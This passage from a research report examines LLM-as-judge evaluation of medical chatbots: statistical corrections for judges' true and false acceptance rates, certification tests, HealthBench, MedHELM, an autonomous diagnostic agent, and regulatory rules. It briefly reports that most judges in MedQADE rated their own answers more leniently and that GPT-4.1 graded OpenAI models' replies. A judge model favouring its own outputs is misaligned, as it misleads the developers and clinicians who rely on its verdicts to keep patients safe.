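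However, the result is very sensitive to errors in the two rates. The table shows what a developer would conclude from the same pass rate after misjudging one of them.

| Assumed TPR | Assumed TNR | Estimated share valid | Estimated wrong answers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% (correct) | 25% (correct) | 92.5% | 75 |
| 96% | 20% | 90.2% | 98 |
| 96% | 30% | 93.9% | 61 |
| 95% | 25% | 97.1% | 29 |
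| 97% | 25% | 88.3% | 117 |

This instability comes from the small denominator, TPR + TNR − 1. It is the P_c of earlier sections, also known as Youden's J, and here it is only 0.21, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by almost five. If P_c were 0.85, the same error would grow by less than a fifth.

A one-point error in the TPR distorts the estimated failure rate more here than a five-point error in the TNR, because the TPR applies to 925 of the 1,000 answers. A developer who worries only about the judge's leniency and measures the TPR carelessly could therefore get the failure rate badly wrong.

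### How many answers experts have to label

Measuring a TNR takes wrong answers. To estimate a TNR near 25% to within five points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 290

of them. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, experts have to label about 5,800 randomly chosen answers to find that many. At ten minutes each, the time physicians needed to score a summary in Croxford and colleagues' study, this would take nearly 970 hours.

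Quicker ways of collecting wrong answers can distort the TNR. If experts look for errors among the answers the judge rejected, they find only errors it caught. If a program inserts errors into correct answers, as in Ghafouri's study, the resulting TNR may not apply to real errors.

The larger problem is that once experts have labelled 5,800 random answers, those labels alone would give the failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The Rogan-Gladen estimate, which corrects the judge's verdicts using error rates measured on the same labels, would have a margin of about 2.6 points even with unlimited new verdicts.

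Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge is more precise than the labels alone. If the judge's true positive and true negative rates are equal, both must be at least 85%, and a judge at 85% helps only when about half of the answers are wrong. A better chatbot requires a more accurate judge. By the same formula, both rates must exceed about 94% when 92.5% of the chatbot's answers are valid.

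Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, came closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of how often people preferred each of six models. The 95% confidence intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

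### Fitting many judges at once

Jain and colleagues try to get more out of the labels by using 14 judges and 14 models together. Their regression works as follows:

1. Every judge grades every model's feedback, which gives 196 pass rates.
2. The pass-rate equation predicts each of these from three unknowns: the model's share of valid feedback and the judge's TPR and TNR. Across all models and judges, there are 42 unknowns.
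3. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the 196 observed rates.
4. For models with expert labels, the program also pays a penalty if its values stray from the measured ones. Errors in the TNR count ten times as much as errors in the TPR.
5. To assess a new model, all the judges grade its output, and the program repeats the fit with the extra row of pass rates.

The fourth step is essential because, without labels, the program can raise every model's estimated share of valid feedback and adjust the judges' rates so that the predicted pass rates stay the same. The observed rates don't show which version is true. With no labelled models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. One labelled model reduced the error to about the level of the minority veto, and five reduced it to 1.2 points.

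The improvement is real but smaller than these figures suggest. The 15.8 points is the largest error across six models, while the 1.2 points is an average of six errors, because calibrating on five models left only one for testing each time. The minority veto's 2.8 points is also a maximum, so the claimed twofold improvement over it compares an average with a maximum.

The six labelled models were also very similar. Experts considered between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback valid for five of them, and 86.5% for GPT-4. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each model would match the average of the other five gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression does better, but it needs about 5,000 labelled comments. It also produces a single estimate with no confidence interval, so it can't certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

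### Testing the failure rate against a limit

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn certification into a hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, meaning its failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies it only if the data make that assumption implausible. It requires a small set of answers with expert labels and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts, both drawn at random from the same system's output. The judge must also do better than chance.

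The developer first estimates the judge's TPR and TNR from the labelled set. These give the rejection rate to expect from a system exactly at the limit. If the limit is *a*, that rate is

*r* = *a* × TNR + (1 − *a*) × (1 − TPR).

With a limit of 10% and the lenient judge, *r* is 6.1%. A rejection rate slightly below that could be due to chance, so the test subtracts a safety margin. For a 5% risk of certifying an unsafe system, the margin is

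1.645 × √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *a*² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*w* + (1 − *a*)² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*v*],

where *n* is the number of answers with only a verdict from the judge, and *w* and *v* are the numbers of wrong and valid answers in the labelled set. The system passes if the judge rejects less than *r* minus this margin. (Feng and colleagues count failures as the positive cases, so their true positive rate is the TNR here.)

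The risk of certifying an unsafe system stays close to the chosen 5%, even with a poor judge. When labels are scarce, the margin grows and the test becomes harder to pass. A lenient judge can still make the test useless by causing safe systems to fail too.

Suppose a chatbot gives 7.5% wrong answers and the limit is 10%. The lenient judge would reject 5.6% of its answers, only half a percentage point less than it would reject from a chatbot at the limit. By the formula above, the developer would need about 13,000 labelled answers for an 80% chance of certifying this chatbot, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. With expert labels alone, about 820 would be enough.

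Feng and colleagues derive a rule for predicting whether a judge will help a developer. The lenient judge falls far short of meeting it. The rule is also harder to meet when the system fails less often, which is a problem in medicine, where a system worth certifying should fail rarely. The 5% guarantee is an approximation that improves with larger samples, and they warn that it may be less accurate when failures are rare. Their experiments used toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, with limits such as 25%, far looser than a clinic would want.

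The developer must also choose the judge using separate data. Trying several judges on the labelled set and keeping the one with the best result would raise the risk of certifying an unsafe system above 5%.

### Correcting the average without modelling the judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's pass rate without estimating a TPR or TNR. It measures the difference between the judge's pass rate and the experts' on labelled answers, then subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the rest. Suppose experts accept 370 of 400 labelled answers (92.5%) and the judge accepts 378 (94.5%), so the judge's rate is 2 points too high. If the judge passes 94.0% of another 100,000 answers, the PPI estimate is 92.0%.

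The method assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers to be assessed. If they are, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as Chen, Lu and colleagues explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). They also prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

PPI can still be less precise than the labels alone, because a poor judge adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ reduces this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

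estimate = experts' valid share + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − its pass rate on labelled answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the judge's ratings no weight. For the lenient judge, the best value is about 0.28.

The table shows how many labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 expert labels used without a judge. It compares the lenient judge with the one from the Mayo Clinic study, which had a TPR of 94.6% and a TNR of 90.2%. The figures follow from the published variance formulas, assuming random labels and unlimited verdicts.

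| Method | Lenient judge, 92.5% valid | Mayo Clinic judge, 92.5% valid | Mayo Clinic judge, 72.2% valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 16,200 | 1,080 | 430 |
| PPI | 1,340 | 800 | 330 |
| PPI++ | 940 | 520 | 300 |

With the best of these methods, the lenient judge saves the experts 60 of every 1,000 labels. The Mayo Clinic judge would save them about half their work on a good chatbot and 70% on the one it actually graded. A judge's value for certification therefore depends heavily on its ability to recognise wrong answers, which no formula can replace.

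A test on law questions shows the same thing with real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged the reasoning that a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, gave for its multiple-choice answers. Gemma 3 was right 33.4% of the time, but the judge accepted 72.3% of its reasoning. The judge showed clear agreeableness bias, with a TPR of 86.2% and a TNR of 27.9%.

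With about 370 of Gemma 3's own answers labelled, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was 1.9% (confidence interval 0% to 37.8%). PPI++ used half of those labels and gave an estimate of 36.7% (29.2% to 44.8%). This is close to the true value, but the interval is no narrower than one computed from the same labels without a judge.

### Limiting how bad the judge can be

The Rogan-Gladen estimator can fail badly when a small set of labels happens to give an implausible TPR or TNR. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use constrained maximum likelihood estimation, which restricts each of these rates to a plausible range. It then finds the failure rate, and the TPR and TNR within their ranges, that together make the observed labels and verdicts most likely. Each range is estimated from the labelled answers and narrows as their number grows. By default,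 it is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels.

The method reduces random variation but introduces a small bias. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels.

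These savings are useful, but a lower average error does not certify that a system is safe enough. A method can be closer to the truth on average and still understate the failure rate more often than a safety limit allows. The theory also covers only rates fixed at a single value, not the ranges used in practice. If a developer fixes the rates at wrong values, having the judge grade more data does not remove the resulting bias.

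The theory does show why a developer might want to treat the judge's TPR and TNR as known anyway, since nearly all of the judge's potential value depends on getting these rates from a source other than the labelled answers. Suppose the developer has 1,000 labelled answers and 100,000 more with verdicts from the lenient judge. If the developer knew the exact rates, the verdicts would cut the variance of the estimate almost sevenfold. If the rates have to be estimated from the 1,000 labels, the verdicts cut it by only about 6%.

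### When error rates come from another model

A developer who has measured a judge's TPR and TNR on last year's chatbot would like to use the same values for this year's. Jain and colleagues assume this is possible when they apply their regression to a model without labels.

Lee and colleagues show that borrowed rates work if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, and not on who wrote it or what kind of error it contains. The Rogan-Gladen estimator then stays accurate even if the new chatbot is much better or worse than the old one, but PPI with the old labels does not. Suppose 92.5% of the old chatbot's answers were valid, 80% of the new one's are, and the lenient judge passes 91.8% of the new answers. The Rogan-Gladen estimator correctly gives 80%. PPI subtracts 1.9 points, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true valid rate for the old chatbot, and gives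 89.9%.

Earlier results suggest that a judge's error rates change. GPT-4o's true negative rate was much lower on hard computer tasks than on the full set, and most judges in MedQADE rated their own answers more leniently than other judges did.

Fiedler tested what happens when a developer uses rates measured on one model to correct another model's scores. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time, 4.8 points more than Qwen 2.5 7B's 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's valid reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. When Fiedler applied the rates measured on Qwen to both models, Gemma 3 came out 33 points worse, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's raw pass rates had put Gemma 3 only 12.7 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

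Labelling both models' answers did not fully solve the problem. The Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. PPI++ showed that Gemma 3 was better but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, three times its true size.

The size of the error from borrowed rates follows from a formula in the same paper:

bias in *g* = [*g* × (change in TPR) − (1 − *g*) × (change in TNR)] / (borrowed TPR + borrowed TNR − 1).

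Each change is the judge's rate on the new chatbot minus the borrowed rate. If the lenient judge's TPR is 95% on the new chatbot instead of the borrowed 96%, a chatbot with 92.5% valid answers appears to have 88.1%. This underestimate could keep a good system out of use.

A lower TNR is more dangerous. Suppose the new chatbot is still wrong 7.5% of the time, but its errors are subtler and the judge catches only 10% of them. If the clinic still used the old TNR of 25%, it would estimate that 97.9% of answers were valid. Its estimate of the failure rate would fall from 7.5% to 2.1%, although the chatbot's errors had only become harder for the judge to detect.

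Checking whether the rates carry over requires labelling answers from the new model, which the developer hoped to avoid. Fiedler recommends measuring P_c separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, there is strong reason not to share the rates, but sharing can be unsafe even when it includes zero. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the borrowed rates made Gemma 3 appear 8.9 points less accurate than the other model, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

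### An average does not identify the patient

Even an accurate overall failure rate can hide a dangerously high rate in one group of patients. Suppose one in ten of a chatbot's patients takes a blood thinner. If the chatbot is wrong 30% of the time for them and 5% of the time for everyone else, its overall failure rate is 7.5%, and a test with a 10% limit would correctly certify it. A developer could test each group separately, but would then need labelled answers for every group.

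A correction also doesn't change the individual verdicts. In the earlier example, the clinic would learn from a perfect correction that about 56 of the 944 accepted answers were wrong, but not which ones. An accepted answer still has a 5.9% chance of being wrong, compared with 7.5% before the judge read it. If the judge accepted the reply that told the woman on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe, someone would have to read the accepted answers to find it.

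## Where are model judges already relied on in medicine, and what do official rules require?

Medicine so far uses model judges mostly in research. They score the benchmarks that companies use to compare medical models, and they grade diagnoses in studies that compare AI systems with doctors. Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, but this is little evidence of its true negative rate. Official rules call for evaluation and human oversight of medical AI, but requiring evaluation doesn't settle whether a model may do it.

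### HealthBench and its successor

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, uses GPT-4.1 as the judge for every score. The model decides which of the relevant grading criteria each reply meets, and those verdicts add up to the score. HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the judge agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports this agreement as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "criterion met" and "criterion not met". Macro F1 ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the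 judge and doctors, and from 0.569 to 0.730 among doctors.

Macro F1 is harder to inflate than plain agreement, because a judge that called every criterion met would score at most 0.5. But it doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict. If replies meet half of the criteria, a judge that recognises 90% of the met criteria and 45% of the unmet ones is far too generous, yet it has the same macro F1, 0.66, as a far too strict judge with those rates reversed. Li, Akhtar and colleagues don't report a TNR alongside the F1 scores.

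The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 was the grader, so it was grading its own replies and those of another OpenAI model. In MedQADE, four of five judges accepted their own answers more often than judges from other model families accepted those answers. A single agreement figure for all replies would not reveal such a preference.

HealthBench's scoring could also hide a dangerous omission. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, calls this scoring compensatory because points for some criteria can make up for points lost on others. A reply to the woman on warfarin could therefore lose some points for leaving out emergency care but still earn others for clarity and tone. The Chinese benchmark uses a threshold instead, and pairs GPT-5.1 with a small judge that physicians supervised.

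In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. According to OpenMFM's teaching slides, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians adjudicated each example. That is good evidence of the cases' quality, but it doesn't measure how accurately a judge applies the criteria. The benchmark also adjusts scores for length bias (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

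Companies already use these scores in advertising. In *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, for example, Corti uses its product's HealthBench Professional result to promote it to developers.

### The MedHELM jury

MedHELM, a benchmark that ranks models across many clinical tasks, uses a jury of language models to score them. Its creators recruited 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the jury's scores and the clinicians', compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

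The jury did about as well as a clinician by this measure, but neither figure is high. A simple model shows how much room for improvement remains. Suppose each clinician's score combines a view that all clinicians share with an independent error of their own. If two clinicians' scores have a correlation of 0.43, each clinician's scores have a correlation with the shared view of

√0.43 ≈ 0.66.

A perfect judge, one that always gave the shared view, would therefore reach 0.66 with a single clinician. The jury's 0.47 implies a correlation with the shared view of 0.47 / 0.66, or about 0.72. On these assumptions, the jury follows the shared view slightly better than one clinician. The calculation treats the ICC as an ordinary correlation and assumes the jury was compared with one clinician at a time. If its scores were compared with an average of several clinicians, 0.47 would imply a lower correlation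 with the shared view.

As in Croxford and colleagues' study, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) doesn't provide a true negative rate. Some versions of the ICC also ignore a constant difference between raters, so a jury could rate every answer a point too high without lowering its ICC. This matters because hospital committees may consult such scores when choosing a model, as Pakull and colleagues note.

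### An autonomous medical agent

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) used judges to compare physicians with MIRA, an AI system that runs on GPT-4o. MIRA works in a simulated hospital record system, where it questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment, using data from real emergency cases. On 311 cases, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians.

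A model judge decided which diagnoses were right by comparing each one with the diagnosis in the hospital's records. To check the judge, one board-certified physician graded 200 cases without knowing whether MIRA or a person had made the diagnosis. The physician agreed with the judge 96.5% of the time. Most of the seven disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" should count as pneumonia.

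Ferber and colleagues report no TNR for this check, but the figures limit how low it could be. If a fifth of the 200 diagnoses were wrong, a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the physician only 80% of the time. Even if all seven of the actual judge's disagreements were false acceptances, it would have rejected 33 of the 40 wrong diagnoses, a TNR of 82.5%. That would be much better than the typical judge in Jain and colleagues' Python study, although its task, matching a diagnosis to a known answer, was easier.

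The judge's errors are also unlikely to explain MIRA's lead. If half of the 200 diagnoses were MIRA's and all seven errors favoured it, the errors would have raised its accuracy in the sample by seven points, less than its 9.7-point lead. In 37 cases with one diagnosis from MIRA and one from a person, Ferber and colleagues found no sign that the judge favoured either, though there were too few disagreements to detect a small preference.

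Another judge decided whether treatment followed medical guidelines. It agreed with the physician on 94.5% of 256 checks, and its error rates did not differ between MIRA's decisions and the physicians'. One physician provided the reference verdicts for both judges, so we can't tell from the study how often a second physician would have disagreed.

### How often researchers check judges against clinicians

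These three examples had more checking than most. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies published up to January 2026 that used a model judge. Thirteen involved no human experts. The other 36 had a median of three experts, and only five had 20 or more.

The experts took part in three ways. Some wrote or labelled a reference standard to compare with the judge's verdicts, which Li, Akhtar and colleagues consider the strongest method. Some scored the same answers as the judge, and others reviewed a sample of its verdicts afterwards. This last method doesn't provide the comparison on individual answers that a TNR requires.

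Few of the 49 studies directly tested for the judge's mistakes. None gave the judge known errors of varying severity to see whether it separated minor ones from dangerous ones. None examined whether it accounted for the patient's circumstances, such as the warfarin in the invented conversation.

A larger review, by Li and colleagues, covers the 134 studies mentioned at the start of this report. It is more positive about judges, but its summary figures come from only a few of those studies:

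| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

None of these measures separates false acceptances from false rejections. They also depend on the test material and on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. In one study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. In another, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51% of the time.

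A third review, *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), describes a study that provides evidence against a general agreeableness bias. Diekmann and colleagues tested five open models as judges of answers to patients' questions. The researchers wrote 35 plausible-sounding answers that contradicted medical consensus, and the judges caught almost all of them. On 1,080 ordinary answers, the judges matched the experts' labels for medical consensus 97.6% of the time on average, so they weren't rejecting everything.

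Direct contradictions of consensus may be easier to spot than the errors chatbots usually make. The same judges were much less accurate about missing content (68.2% on average) and the extent of possible harm (70.0%).

### The case for using judges

The strongest reason to use a model judge is the shortage of clinicians' time. Genovese and colleagues report that clinicians spent 1,618 hours, or about 40 weeks of full-time work, labelling 13,290 statements to test one system in Chung and colleagues' fact-checking study. In another study they describe, a GPT-4o judge cut the time to evaluate a set of medical answers from about six hours to 35 minutes. It also found errors that the human reviewer had missed, including an answer about asthma treatment that listed drugs that don't treat asthma.

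Without a judge, many answers would go unchecked. A clinic that can afford to have doctors read 200 replies a month learns little about an error that occurs only rarely in 100,000 replies. A judge with a modest TNR would catch some of those errors, provided staff don't take its approval as proof that a reply is safe.

Human raters also disagree with each other, so a developer who demanded perfect agreement from a model judge would be asking for more than clinicians achieve. In Diekmann and colleagues' study, three experts agreed completely on only 66.3% of the responses. In Chung and colleagues' study, clinicians agreed on 88.5% of the short claims taken from model-written text, but on 66.6% of the sentences written by people.

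A judge that errs mostly in one direction is a problem even though clinicians also disagree with each other. On a panel of doctors, a strict member and a lenient one can partly offset each other, but adding judges doesn't help if they all miss the same errors. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that agreement between a judge and the system it grades may be "shared ignorance".

### Three possible uses

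Pakull and colleagues consider three uses for judges after their German hospital audit, and reach a different verdict on each.

They think a judge may be good enough to rank versions of a model offline, before patients or clinicians see the output. Its scores can be too high as long as the excess is the same for every version. This condition fails if the new version's errors are subtler, as in the earlier example. Developers should report the known bias with the scores.

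When Pakull and colleagues replaced the clinicians with gpt-oss-120b in comparisons of discharge summaries, 41.7% of the winners changed. Each comparison paired a human-written summary with a model-written one, so the result may not apply to comparisons between two versions of the same model. It does show that a model judge can be unreliable even when a developer needs only a ranking, not a pass mark.

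The second use is to select output for clinicians to read. Pakull and colleagues accept this as long as people remain responsible for the final decision. The table applies this use to the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, 75 of them wrong, assuming each judge keeps the error rates from its own study. The Qwen model's false-alarm rate is the earlier estimate of one in three.

| Judge | Answers clinicians must read | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers missed |
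| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical judge in the Python study | 56 | 19 | 56 |
| Large Qwen model on German letters | about 376 | 68 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash at the Mayo Clinic | 118 | 68 | 7 |

The Mayo Clinic judge would save clinicians nearly nine-tenths of the reading and still find most of the errors. The Qwen model would find as many errors but leave clinicians three times as much to read. The lenient judge would leave them the least to read, but it would miss most of the wrong answers.

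Clinicians also need to read some of the accepted answers to find errors the judge missed. With the lenient judge, a random sample of 50 accepted answers would contain at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time, while most such samples from the Mayo Clinic judge would contain none.

Pakull and colleagues reject the third use, in which a judge approves output without human review. Even their most sensitive judge missed a tenth of the harmful errors. They didn't test closed models, which might do better. They also warn that success at one kind of judging may not carry over to another, so a judge that scores summaries well may still fail to stop a dangerous reply.

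Li and colleagues suggest an intermediate step called silent mode. The judge grades real cases as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its verdicts and nobody acts on them. Researchers could then measure its errors under ordinary working conditions without affecting patients' care.

### What official rules ask for

Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that official rules are increasing the need for automated evaluation. They cite texts from the United States, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO).

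The American text is guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will change its AI software and test the changes. Li, Akhtar and colleagues say that the guidance "mandates ongoing evaluation" of AI that changes over time, including language models. "Mandates" is too strong, because FDA guidance makes nonbinding recommendations.

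The EU's AI Act imposes transparency and human oversight duties on high-risk AI systems. The classification depends on what a system is for, so not every medical AI system or language model is high-risk. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new starting dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

The WHO warns about hallucinations and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The warning about automation bias applies to model judges as much as to chatbots, because a clinician may read a reply less carefully after a judge has passed it.

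The argument for automated judges goes further than these requirements. A manufacturer could meet a duty of ongoing evaluation by having clinicians read regular samples, and a duty of human oversight is a reason not to let a judge work alone. The requirements, as Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe them, don't establish whether a regulator would accept a judge's verdicts as evidence of safety. They also cite no British rules in their argument. A developer who wants to rely on a judge would have to ask the relevant regulator, such as the FDA or the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

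A judge may need regulatory approval if its verdicts affect care. Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose a framework, MedJUDGE, with three levels of risk. The lowest covers research and teaching. The middle covers work that a person must verify before clinical use, such as checking the quality of notes. At the highest, the judge's output directly informs a decision about a patient, such as whether to stop a drug. They think a judge used this way may count as a medical device under American rules, and they call for tests in real clinical settings, continuous monitoring and early contact with the FDA. They describe the framework's numerical pass marks as starting points that still need testing.

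Pakull and colleagues propose that hospitals store each verdict in their record systems with its time and the judge's version, prompt and random seed. They think this would suit the accountability expected of high-risk systems under the AI Act. If a chatbot's reply harmed a patient, the hospital could identify which version of the judge had approved it and find other replies that version had approved.
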